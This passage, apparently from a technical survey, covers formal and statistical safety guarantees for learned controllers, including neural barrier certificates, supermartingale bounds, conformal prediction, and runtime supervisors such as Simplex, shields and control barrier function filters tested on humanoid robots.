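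Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge training with verification. Their training penalty adds up bounds on the worst violation of each barrier condition, computed by enclosing the network's outputs and gradients in zonotopes. The boundary h = 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the program must enclose it again each round by splitting the state space and discarding pieces that contain no boundary point. If the penalty reaches zero, every barrier condition holds and the network is a valid certificate.

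### What verifiers have managed

Verifying a barrier network takes more than bounding its output, because ḣ is the product of the network's gradient and the plant's velocity. Vertovec and colleagues obtain bounds on the gradient through the chain rule, layer by layer. For the product of two uncertain quantities p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, they use the fact that (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀.

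The right-hand side is linear, so the usual bound propagation can continue. Tests covered six systems with two to four state variables and compared the method with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
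| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal in both cases where dReal finished, and the experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card. The last row is presumably the pole on a cart, the only system with four state variables. It needed about 120 times as many regions as any of the others.

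Vertovec and colleagues list every system as "100% certified". This figure is the share of the state space that passes the check, and a state passes automatically if h is negative at that state. A network that is negative everywhere would therefore score 100% without certifying any safe states. For one system, they report a larger invariant set than an earlier method found, but they give no volumes.

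Their condition also doesn't cover runs that leave the state space through its outer edges. For the pole on a cart, the only safety requirement is that the cart stays within 2 units of the centre, and the inequality is checked only for pole angles up to 30 degrees. Unless the certified set stays clear of the 30-degree limit, the pole could tip past it into states where nobody has checked the inequality.

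Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, training from ten random starting networks for each. They found a valid certificate every time, in 0.5 to 19 seconds on average, including training. Each certificate had to cover a starting set chosen in advance, which rules out functions that certify nothing. On the linear system with eight variables, their method took 1.0 seconds, FOSSIL took 47.7 and the sum-of-squares tool PRoTECT took 67.8. FOSSIL was faster than their method on four of the 13 systems, although they describe it as consistently slower. On one of these four, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and their method took 19.

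Both sets of experiments verify neural certificates for plants that have no neural network controller. With such a controller, the verifier would have to bound two networks at once, so these times probably underestimate how long it would take to verify a complete AI-controlled machine.

### When the search fails

A failed search for a certificate does not show that a system is unsafe, just as an "unknown" from a reachability tool does not. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried 12 combinations of network and boundary-enclosure settings on a two-variable system with exponential terms. In eight of them, none of the ten training runs produced a certificate, even though a certificate found with other settings proves the system safe. The perfect success rate in their main results therefore depends partly on choosing suitable settings for each system.

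Sometimes the whole family of candidates is too narrow. Mathematicians have proved that, under mild conditions, every asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function, but it need not be a polynomial or a small network. Amir Ali Ahmadi and colleagues gave a striking example in 2011:

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

Every run converges to the origin, but no polynomial Lyapunov function proves this for the whole plane. This is because x can first grow by a factor that rises exponentially with the starting value of y, and no polynomial Lyapunov function can decrease along all such runs. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² does decrease along every run and proves convergence.

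Having many state variables is the other common cause of failure. Even with adaptive splitting, the pole on a cart required three million regions. On three related linear systems, PRoTECT took 0.8 seconds with four variables, 7.7 seconds with six, and 67.8 seconds with eight.

However, some systems with more variables are easier. Kranzlmüller and colleagues took 1.1 seconds for a system with nine variables and 19 seconds for the exponential system with two. They conclude that the size of the network needed depends more on the complexity of the dynamics than on the number of variables.

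### One certificate per agent

Many large systems consist of similar parts that affect only their neighbours, such as cars in a convoy. Zhou and colleagues give each agent its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and barrier function hᵢ. An agent's V may rise for a while, as long as its neighbours account for the rise. With two agents, the conditions could be

V̇₁ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and V̇₂ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Adding the two inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ changes at a rate of at most −(V₁ + V₂), so the total falls exponentially and both agents settle. If the influence of each neighbour were 3 instead of 1, the bound on the total would grow and the proof would fail.

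For more agents, the coefficients form a matrix. The proof works if the entries for other agents' influence are nonnegative and every eigenvalue of the matrix has a negative real part. If a neighbour moves out of range, its term drops out, which can only lower the bound. The barrier conditions have a similar form, ḣᵢ ≥ μᵢ₁h₁ + μᵢ₂h₂ + …, where the coefficients for other agents are again nonnegative. If agent i reaches its boundary (hᵢ = 0) while the others are still safe, the right-hand side is at least zero, so hᵢ can't be falling.

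This lets the verifier check one agent at a time. Four robots with three state variables each have a joint state of 12 variables, but each Vᵢ takes only three inputs. Each hᵢ also takes the states of nearby robots, so the computation needed for each check depends on how many robots are nearby, not on the total number.

In simulation, the trained controllers steered a leader and three followers in formation past three round obstacles. Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to a convoy of four vehicles. They verified a learned model of each plant and added a safety margin for the model's error. But they measured this error only at grid points, so the guarantee could fail if the error is larger between them.

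They also propose training certificates on a small group of agents and reusing them in a larger one. Their theorem allows a new group to reuse the certificates if each of its agents matches a different agent in the verified group, with the same dynamics and corresponding neighbours. The new group therefore can't have more agents than the verified one, so the theorem as stated does not cover reuse in a larger group.

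A larger group could still use copies of the same certificates if someone checks the new matrix. In a chain where each agent has the coefficient −2 for itself and 1 for each neighbour, the guaranteed rate of decay with two agents is 1 per unit of time, as above. With ten agents, the largest eigenvalue is −0.08, so the chain is still stable, but the guaranteed decay is about twelve times slower. If each agent had three neighbours, the largest eigenvalue would be −2 + 3 = 1, and the same certificates would not prove that the group is stable.

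## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A barrier function can prove that a system stays safe in every gust of wind up to a chosen size. If that size is too small, the proof won't apply when a stronger gust comes. If it is very large, the controller has to withstand the worst gust at every step, and often no controller can. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure and bound it.

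A claim such as "the machine stays safe with probability 99%" can come from calculation or observation. To calculate the probability, an engineer assumes a noise model, which gives the probability of each disturbance, and works out the chance of failure. The result is a theorem about the model, and nobody has to run the machine. To estimate the probability from observation, the engineer runs the machine or a simulator many times and infers how often it fails. This requires no equations, but the runs may have been lucky, so the claim must also state a confidence level. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that bounds from sampled runs limit how often violations occur but need not cover the worst case.

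### Supermartingale certificates

Let B be a function of the state that is never negative and is at least λ in every unsafe state. Suppose that, from any safe state, the expected value of B grows by at most c in one step. Then

P(B reaches λ within N steps) ≤ (B(x₀) + cN)/λ.

The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which a gambling example can explain. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever holding 50 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always quit at 50 would end up with more than 1 dollar on average, which is impossible in such games. The gambler's money is a supermartingale, meaning a quantity that never rises on average. B may rise by up to c per step on average, but adding the growth still allowed after k steps, c(N − k), gives a supermartingale that starts at B(x₀) + cN.

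Suppose the cart from the small example starts at x₀ = 0.1 and random wind pushes it, so that x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where w has mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. With B = x², the expected value of B after one step is 0.25x² + 0.0001. This exceeds x² by at most 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. The cart is unsafe beyond |x| = 1, so λ = 1. The probability that the cart becomes unsafe within N = 100 steps is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 2%.

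If the wind follows a bell curve, the true probability is almost zero, because the cart would have to move more than 80 standard deviations from the middle. But the calculation used only the wind's mean and standard deviation, so it also covers rare, violent gusts. For example, suppose the air is still except for a push of 1.05, in either direction, about once in 11,000 steps. This wind has the same standard deviation and has a 0.9% chance of driving the cart out of the safe range within 100 steps.

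More information about the noise gives a better bound. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses Freedman's inequality, which also accounts for the variance and the largest possible jump towards danger. Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from a hazard and can never be more than 10 metres from it. Its distance does not shrink on average, but each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and a maximum of 1 metre. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality gives an upper bound of 50% on the chance of reaching the hazard, and Freedman's gives 0.3%. A worst-case analysis could not rule out a collision after five steps.

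The cart's bound grows with N and reaches 100% after 9,900 steps, when it becomes useless. If the noise has no upper limit, the guarantee must weaken over time because every step carries some risk. A growth limit that depends on the state can make it weaken more slowly. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) uses such a limit, taken from earlier work by Harold Kushner, and its bounds are never worse than those from a constant c.

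### Learned certificates

Many machines only have to reach a goal safely, and then the time limit can disappear, because the task is over when the machine arrives. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a certificate for this case. To prove that the machine reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, a function V ≥ 0 must satisfy three conditions:

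- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

By Ville's inequality, V climbs from 1 to 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. If V never reaches that level, the machine must eventually reach the goal, because V is never negative and so cannot keep falling by ε forever.

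Žikelić and his co-authors train V and the controller together, as two neural networks, using the same loop of training and checking that other researchers use for Lyapunov functions. The verifier checks the third condition on a grid of states. At each grid point, the check requires enough extra decrease in V to cover the states in between, and a steeper V requires a larger extra decrease.

High probabilities are hard to prove because they require a much steeper V, which in turn requires a much finer grid. For p = 90%, V has to rise from 1 to 10 between the starting states and the unsafe ones. For p = 99.9999%, it has to rise from 1 to a million over the same distance. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8 in the second case.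 They also compute tighter limits on how steep the networks are.

| Task | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues, 2022 | Badings and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999%, 42 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | – | 99.9999%, 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | – | 99.99%, 400 s |
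| Four-variable test | 4 | – | 99.99%, up to 90 min |

The four-variable test succeeded in only five of ten attempts, so four variables was roughly the method's limit in 2024. The probabilities also apply to controllers that the training loop had adjusted. When the 2022 team froze three poorly trained controllers and searched only for certificates, it found none. When it let the controllers change too, it proved probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

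Longer tasks need a higher probability for each part to keep the same overall guarantee. If a robot has to complete five legs and each is proved to succeed with at least 93% probability, the guarantee for the whole route is 0.93⁵, or about 70%. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, combine certificates this way for a simulated nine-room building. They also prove that the same certificates imply a higher probability than the 2022 theorem had shown, which raises the guarantee for the whole task.

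*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends these certificates to continuous motion and includes a pendulum with a neural controller as an example. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show that reinforcement learning can yield a certificate as a by-product. Many learning algorithms estimate a value function, the total reward to expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward comes at the goal, and the controller is certain to get there within a bounded average time, the value rises on average as the system approaches the goal. A constant minus the value then falls on average, as a certificate must. The theorem covers continuous states, but the experiments use a small grid world whose values can be calculated exactly. A neural network's estimate of the value would still need a separate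 check.

A noise model can also describe a network's inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into regions and look for those whose outputs are all safe or all unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the chance of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe regions is an upper bound. They tested this on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and a rocket-landing controller, but the bounds apply to a single network output, not a whole flight.

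### Counting failure-free runs

Without a trusted noise model, the simplest evidence is a series of runs with no failures. If the machine fails with probability p in each independent run, it survives n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the machine fails in at most 1% of runs. The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time.

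For a machine with a constant failure rate r per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−rT). If a test runs for T hours without a failure, the upper bound on r at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/T. Civil aviation commonly sets a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. To support that figure, a test would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

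Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They argue that models of how software improves as engineers fix its bugs don't remove the need for excessive testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that measuring software reliability is practical in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The two positions are compatible, since a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour needs only 30,000 hours of testing, which 100 machines can complete in under two weeks.

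The formula also assumes that nobody used the test runs to choose the controller. Suppose a team trains 100 controllers that each fail in 3% of runs, and tests each one 100 times. About five of them will pass without a failure by luck. If the team picks one of those five, the usual bound does not apply, and the team needs to test the controller again on fresh runs.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines sampling with proof. It uses α,β-CROWN to check whether the vehicle stays in its lane for 2,000 independent random samples, then calculates a lower bound on the probability of safety over the whole starting region. If all 2,000 samples passed, the zero-failure formula would put the unsafe share at no more than 0.15%.

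### Searching for failures

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures. Falsification instead searches for starting states and disturbances that make the robustness of the run negative. An optimiser proposes these inputs, a simulator computes the run and its robustness, and the optimiser uses the result to choose the next inputs. The search stops when it finds a violation or runs out of time.

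Suppose the cart starts in the middle and each gust can push it by up to 0.6. Three full pushes in the same direction move it to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is unsafe. If the gusts are uniformly random, only about one three-step run in 5,200 ends in an unsafe position. But an optimiser can use robustness to guide the search. Three pushes of 0.5 leave a margin of 0.125, and three pushes of 0.55 leave 0.0375, so an optimiser that keeps reducing the margin soon finds the failure.

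The margin can be a poor guide when a specification joins two requirements with "and", because only the smaller margin counts. If one requirement has a margin of 3,000 feet of altitude and the other 0.2 radians of roll angle, the robustness depends only on the roll angle. The optimiser gets no information about altitude until that margin falls below 0.2. Rescaling the quantities helps, but somebody has to choose the scales.

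A violation may also depend on a storm too unlikely for any engineer to design for. Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods in the survey by Corso and colleagues, looks for the most probable failure. It trains an adversary, often by reinforcement learning, to control the disturbances. The adversary gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for each improbable disturbance. If the cart's wind follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the most probable sequence that reaches the limit in three steps has pushes of 0.19, 0.38 and 0.76. The last push is the largest because the controller has no time to correct it. This sequence has 15 times the probability density of three equal pushes of 0.57, which also reach the limit.

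When falsification finds no violation, the result is harder to interpret than a series of clean random runs. The 3/n formula doesn't apply, because the optimiser did not draw its runs at random from the conditions of use. Ten thousand runs without a violation could mean that the controller is excellent, or that the optimiser spent most of them around one harmless low point.

### Conformal prediction

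A self-driving car has to predict where a pedestrian will go, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a safety margin, without assuming a particular error distribution or an accurate predictor.

Suppose engineers record 99 encounters with pedestrians that they did not use for training. For each one, they calculate a score, the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any moment of the encounter. They take the 95th smallest score, say 0.8 metres. With probability at least 95%, the prediction will stay within 0.8 metres of the pedestrian's actual position throughout the next encounter. If the car's planner always finds a path that keeps 0.8 metres of extra distance from the predicted positions, the car avoids the pedestrian with at least that probability.

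To prove this, we rank the new score together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 encounters come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old scores only if its rank is 96 or higher, which happens with probability 5%. In general, with n calibration runs and an allowed error α, the margin is the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

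Using one score for the whole encounter avoids adding up error probabilities across time steps. If the engineers instead calibrated each of 20 steps separately at 5%, the probability of an error in at least one step could reach 100%. To keep that probability at or below 5%, they would have to allow 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 encounters.

The same method can test a controller directly. An engineer simulates 99 runs and takes the fifth smallest robustness value. With probability at least 95%, the next run's robustness is at least that value, so the run satisfies the specification if the value is positive.

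The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration data and over situations. With 99 calibration runs, the true figure for a particular set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. If 4% of pedestrians are children who run into the road, the guarantee can still hold even when the predictor is wrong about every one of them.

### The scenario approach

Conformal prediction calibrates a finished predictor, whereas the scenario approach lets engineers use samples to choose the design itself and still bound its failure rate. They draw N disturbances at random and look for the best design that works for all of them. This risks the same problem as in the example of the 100 controllers, because a design fitted to its test cases will naturally pass them. The theory corrects for this by counting the adjustable numbers in the design.

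With one adjustable number, such as a safety margin, the bound is 3/N at 95% confidence, the same as for failure-free runs. For N = 1,000, increasing the count of adjustable numbers from one to ten raises the bound from 0.3% to about 1.6%. The theorem applies only to convex optimisation problems, such as those with linear constraints, so it does not cover neural network training, which is not convex.

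*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that first trains a controller and a certificate in the ordinary way, then uses a linear program to adjust some of the certificate's parameters so that it satisfies constraints at sampled states. This scales to larger systems than the paper's method for proving the constraints everywhere, but it can leave a small set of states where the certificate fails. If the certificate fails on 0.1% of states, the share of unsafe runs may still differ from 0.1%, because a machine might pass through those states on every run or never.

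### When conditions change

All guarantees based on samples assume that the machine will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the calibration data. Suppose a conformal margin is large enough in 96% of encounters on dry roads and 86% in rain. If 10% of the calibration encounters were in rain, the margin is large enough in 95% of encounters overall. In a city where it rains half the time, that drops to 91%, so the failure rate almost doubles even though neither the predictor nor the pedestrians have changed.

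Statisticians call this covariate shift: the mix of situations changes, but behaviour within each situation stays the same. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for it by weighting each calibration run, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. The weight is the probability of the run's situation in use, divided by its probability in the calibration data. In the rain example, each rainy run gets a weight of 5 and each dry run 0.56. But the engineers have to know these probabilities, and weighting can't correct for snow if the calibration data contain no snowy runs. When conditions change gradually in an unknown way, another variant gives recent runs more weight.

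A correction can also keep its promised accuracy by making vaguer predictions. If there are two possible labels, predicting both every time guarantees that the true one is included but gives no information. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore compares the standard and weighted methods on three sets of trajectories, measuring how often the predicted set of labels contains the true one and how large the set is on average.

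Robust conformal prediction keeps its guarantee under a shift of unknown form but limited size. If the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, engineers can keep the failure rate at or below 5% by calibrating for 2%, which means taking the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th. If the shift could be 5 points or more, no finite margin is enough. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust calibration to planning among other road users, where traffic density, visibility or social norms may change. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide how large the shift could be, and the calibration data alone cannot determine that.

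Adaptive conformal inference requires no limit on the distribution shift and adjusts the margin during use. The algorithm widens the margin after each miss (a prediction error larger than the margin) and narrows it slightly after each success. The long-run share of misses then approaches the target even if conditions keep changing. This guarantee is limited for a safety-critical machine because it covers only the average over many predictions, and the algorithm widens the margin only after a miss, which could already have caused a crash.

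Sometimes the controller itself causes the shift. If a car starts leaving wider gaps because its margin has grown, other drivers may cut in more often, and the old calibration data would then no longer describe their behavior. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes repeatedly deploying the controller, collecting new trajectories and recalibrating until the margin settles. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines such repeated updates with a robust form of conformal prediction.

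Certificates based on a noise model have the same weakness, since the real noise may differ from the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for evidence of such a mismatch while the machine runs. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that the certificate will rise by more than its condition allows on average. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the condition holds, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the machine runs.

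The team then changed the simulated machines so that the certificates no longer held. When a linear controller lost 20% of its strength, all three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. When the controller lost 5%, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but the three versions detected this in only 19, 12 and 16 of the 50 runs.

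Some violations occur only in part of the state space. In a heating system with an 8% heating loss, two versions of the monitor detected nothing. The third, which gives more weight to past observations from nearby states, detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. That would take about five minutes on a machine that measures every 0.1 seconds. The monitor can only raise an alarm, so something else has to bring the machine to safety.

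## Monitors and filters that override the AI controller

In runtime assurance, engineers prove that a small supervisor and a backup controller are safe, but don't verify the learned controller. While the machine runs, the supervisor checks each action the learned controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. Because the proof holds whatever the network outputs, the network can be any size, and its developers can retrain it without redoing the proof.

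### The Simplex architecture

For example, suppose a new sorting program is fast but occasionally wrong. A short, proven checker can test each result, and if the result is wrong, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The combination never returns a wrong list, however many bugs the new program has.

In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described Simplex, a control architecture of this kind. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, presents it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

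A car's acceleration can't be undone after its result is checked, so the supervisor must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the car safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup, starting there, keeps the machine in safe, recoverable states forever. The learned controller may act for one more period only if every action it could take would keep the machine in recoverable states throughout that period. Otherwise the backup takes over from a state that the previous check ensured was recoverable, so by induction the machine stays safe.

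For the braking car, the backup is full braking and the worst action is accelerating for a whole period. The switching condition is therefore the rule derived earlier, which ModelPlex can turn into a runtime check.

A common shortcut multiplies the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink by the length of a period. If the car's top speed is 50 m/s, its spare distance can shrink by at most 66.7 m per second, so with a 0.1-second period the shortcut requires 6.67 m to spare at every speed. This is safe, but at 1 m/s the exact condition requires only 0.15 m, so the shortcut would make parking unnecessarily difficult.

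*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the key challenge in a Simplex design. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives this logic from a barrier function. In simulations of a small power grid with several energy sources, the supervisor switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

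*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control forever after a switch. One bad action therefore permanently ends the benefits of the learned controller. The paper's version later returns control to the network and retrains it while the machine runs. The paper applies this version to systems including a rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas. Control should return to the network only when the safety margin is larger than the one that triggers the backup, or the machine may alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

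### Checking the backup while the machine runs

Some backups are too complex to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. The supervisor simulates the proposed action followed by the backup's response. If the simulated run is safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain safe, such as a standstill, the supervisor allows the action and stores the plan. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. A poor backup therefore causes unnecessary interventions rather than accidents. In one of the team's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

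Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, compared this kind of check with one that takes less computation. They used reinforcement learning to train a backup for a simulated car, together with a network that estimates whether a state is still safe. They tested both checks with the same backup, so any difference in safety came from the check. When the supervisor relied on the estimate alone, the car sometimes hit obstacles or crossed walls. When the supervisor simulated the backup until the car stopped, there were no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks.

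However, the simulation has to match the machine. If wind or sensor noise can change the outcome, one simulated run is not enough, and the supervisor must compute an over-approximation of all possible runs before the next decision. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods of this family by the states in which each lets the learned controller act. This measure is useful because a supervisor can be safe without ever letting the network act.

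### Shields computed from a game

A shield rules out individual actions instead of switching to another controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a requirement in linear temporal logic and a finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. Linear temporal logic resembles signal temporal logic but treats time as a series of steps and uses only true-or-false statements.

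Like CESAR's search for control envelopes, the computation treats control as a game against the environment. It starts with all the states that meet the requirement and deletes any state where every action could lead outside the set. Deleting one state may make others unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until it finds no more states to delete. Each remaining state has at least one action that keeps the machine inside the set whatever the environment does. The shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest.

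Their water tank example shows why a shield has to plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before it can be reopened, so the valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game behind these two rules has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

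Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields during learning. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, both versions found the best strategy, but the shielded one found it sooner. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the robot found the best route only when it could propose three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected.

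These early experiments used small or highly simplified models. The shield's guarantee holds only if the finite model includes everything the environment can do. A grid fine enough to describe a machine with many joints would have far too many states.

### The nearest safe action

A control barrier function filter works directly with continuous states and actions. It replaces the requested action u_req with the solution of

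minimize |u − u_req|² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh.

The constraint is the barrier condition introduced earlier, so any action that satisfies it passes unchanged.

Suppose a robot is d = 2 m from a wall and its controller directly sets its speed v toward the wall. With h = d, the distance changes at the rate ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. If α = 1 per second, the filter reduces a request for 5 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged. If the controller also requests sideways motion, the filter leaves that part of the request alone, because sideways motion doesn't bring the robot closer to the wall.

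As the braking car showed, the barrier condition alone does not protect a machine whose controller holds each action for a period T. At the highest allowed speed, the robot's next distance from the wall is

d − αdT = (1 − αT)d,

which stays nonnegative only if αT ≤ 1. With α = 20 and T = 0.1 seconds, a robot 0.3 m from the wall may travel at up to 6 m/s. A request for 5 m/s passes, and the robot hits the wall before the next decision. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove a similar result for curved boundaries. Their bound has an extra error term, which vanishes as the period shrinks.

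The value of α also determines how cautious the filter is. If the robot could stop instantly, it could travel at 20 m/s from 2 m away and stop exactly at the wall after one period of T = 0.1 seconds. Setting α = 10 allows this speed, but α = 1 allows only a tenth of it, so the filter blocks many requests that would have been safe.

Real robots can't stop instantly, which makes a large α dangerous. Slowing down along the speed limit v = αd requires a deceleration of α²d. From 2 m away, this is 0.5 m/s² for α = 0.5 but 18 m/s² for α = 3. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter on a simulated mass that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre and could accelerate by at most 1. When the filter ignored the acceleration limit, 99.95% of runs were safe with α = 0.5 and none were with α = 3. A filter that accounted for the acceleration limit kept every run safe and let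 the controller earn more reward than it did with α = 0.5.

### Humanoid robots with and without a filter

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested a filter on a real Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. A network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the robot's walking, while the filter enforced limits on joint position, speed and torque and prevented collisions between the robot's own parts. The filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, it eliminated them.

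Almost all of the improvement came from torque, where violations fell from 8.97 per second to zero. Joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 per second to 0.80, and a second version of the filter raised them to 1.32. The mass in the robot's official model was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the real robot's weight, and the team could only partly correct this. They prove that if the remaining error in predicted acceleration is at most δ, joint speeds can exceed their limits by at most about δ/λ, where λ plays the same role as α. The filter ran fast enough, taking 0.35 milliseconds of each 2.5-millisecond control period.

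Zhang and colleagues tested how well a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, could follow walking commands without entering an area that might contain a person. They compared their learned filter with barrier filters that treat the robot as a point whose speed can change instantly. The table gives the share of 4,096 runs in which the robot stayed out of the area and the average reward for walking well.

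| Filter | Safe runs | Reward, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 100% |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 86% |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 90% |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 97% |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 98% |
| Learned (FAITH) | 99.95% | 97% |

In the barrier filter's rows, reducing α from 5 to 0.1 made the robot safer but lowered its reward by 8 percentage points. The learned filter avoided most of this trade-off. It had 2 unsafe runs, while the barrier filter with similar reward had about 12. But the learned filter has no formal guarantee, because a neural network estimates which actions are safe. Even under the same simulated conditions, 2 failures in 4,096 runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence. The team also ran the controller on a real G1 but reported no failure rates for those runs.

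### What a filter takes for granted

A filter can enforce only the requirements it contains. In a stress test with a simulated H1, Muraccioli and colleagues commanded high walking speeds. The filter's constraints did not include staying upright. It prevented all violations of the joint limits, but the robot fell every time, after a median of about 3 seconds.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If a sensor always overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.5 m, the filter with α = 1 slows the robot towards a point 0.5 m beyond the wall. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can subtract it from the measured distance, but the robot will then usually stop short of the wall. If the learned controller and the filter share a sensor, a single fault can give both wrong data.

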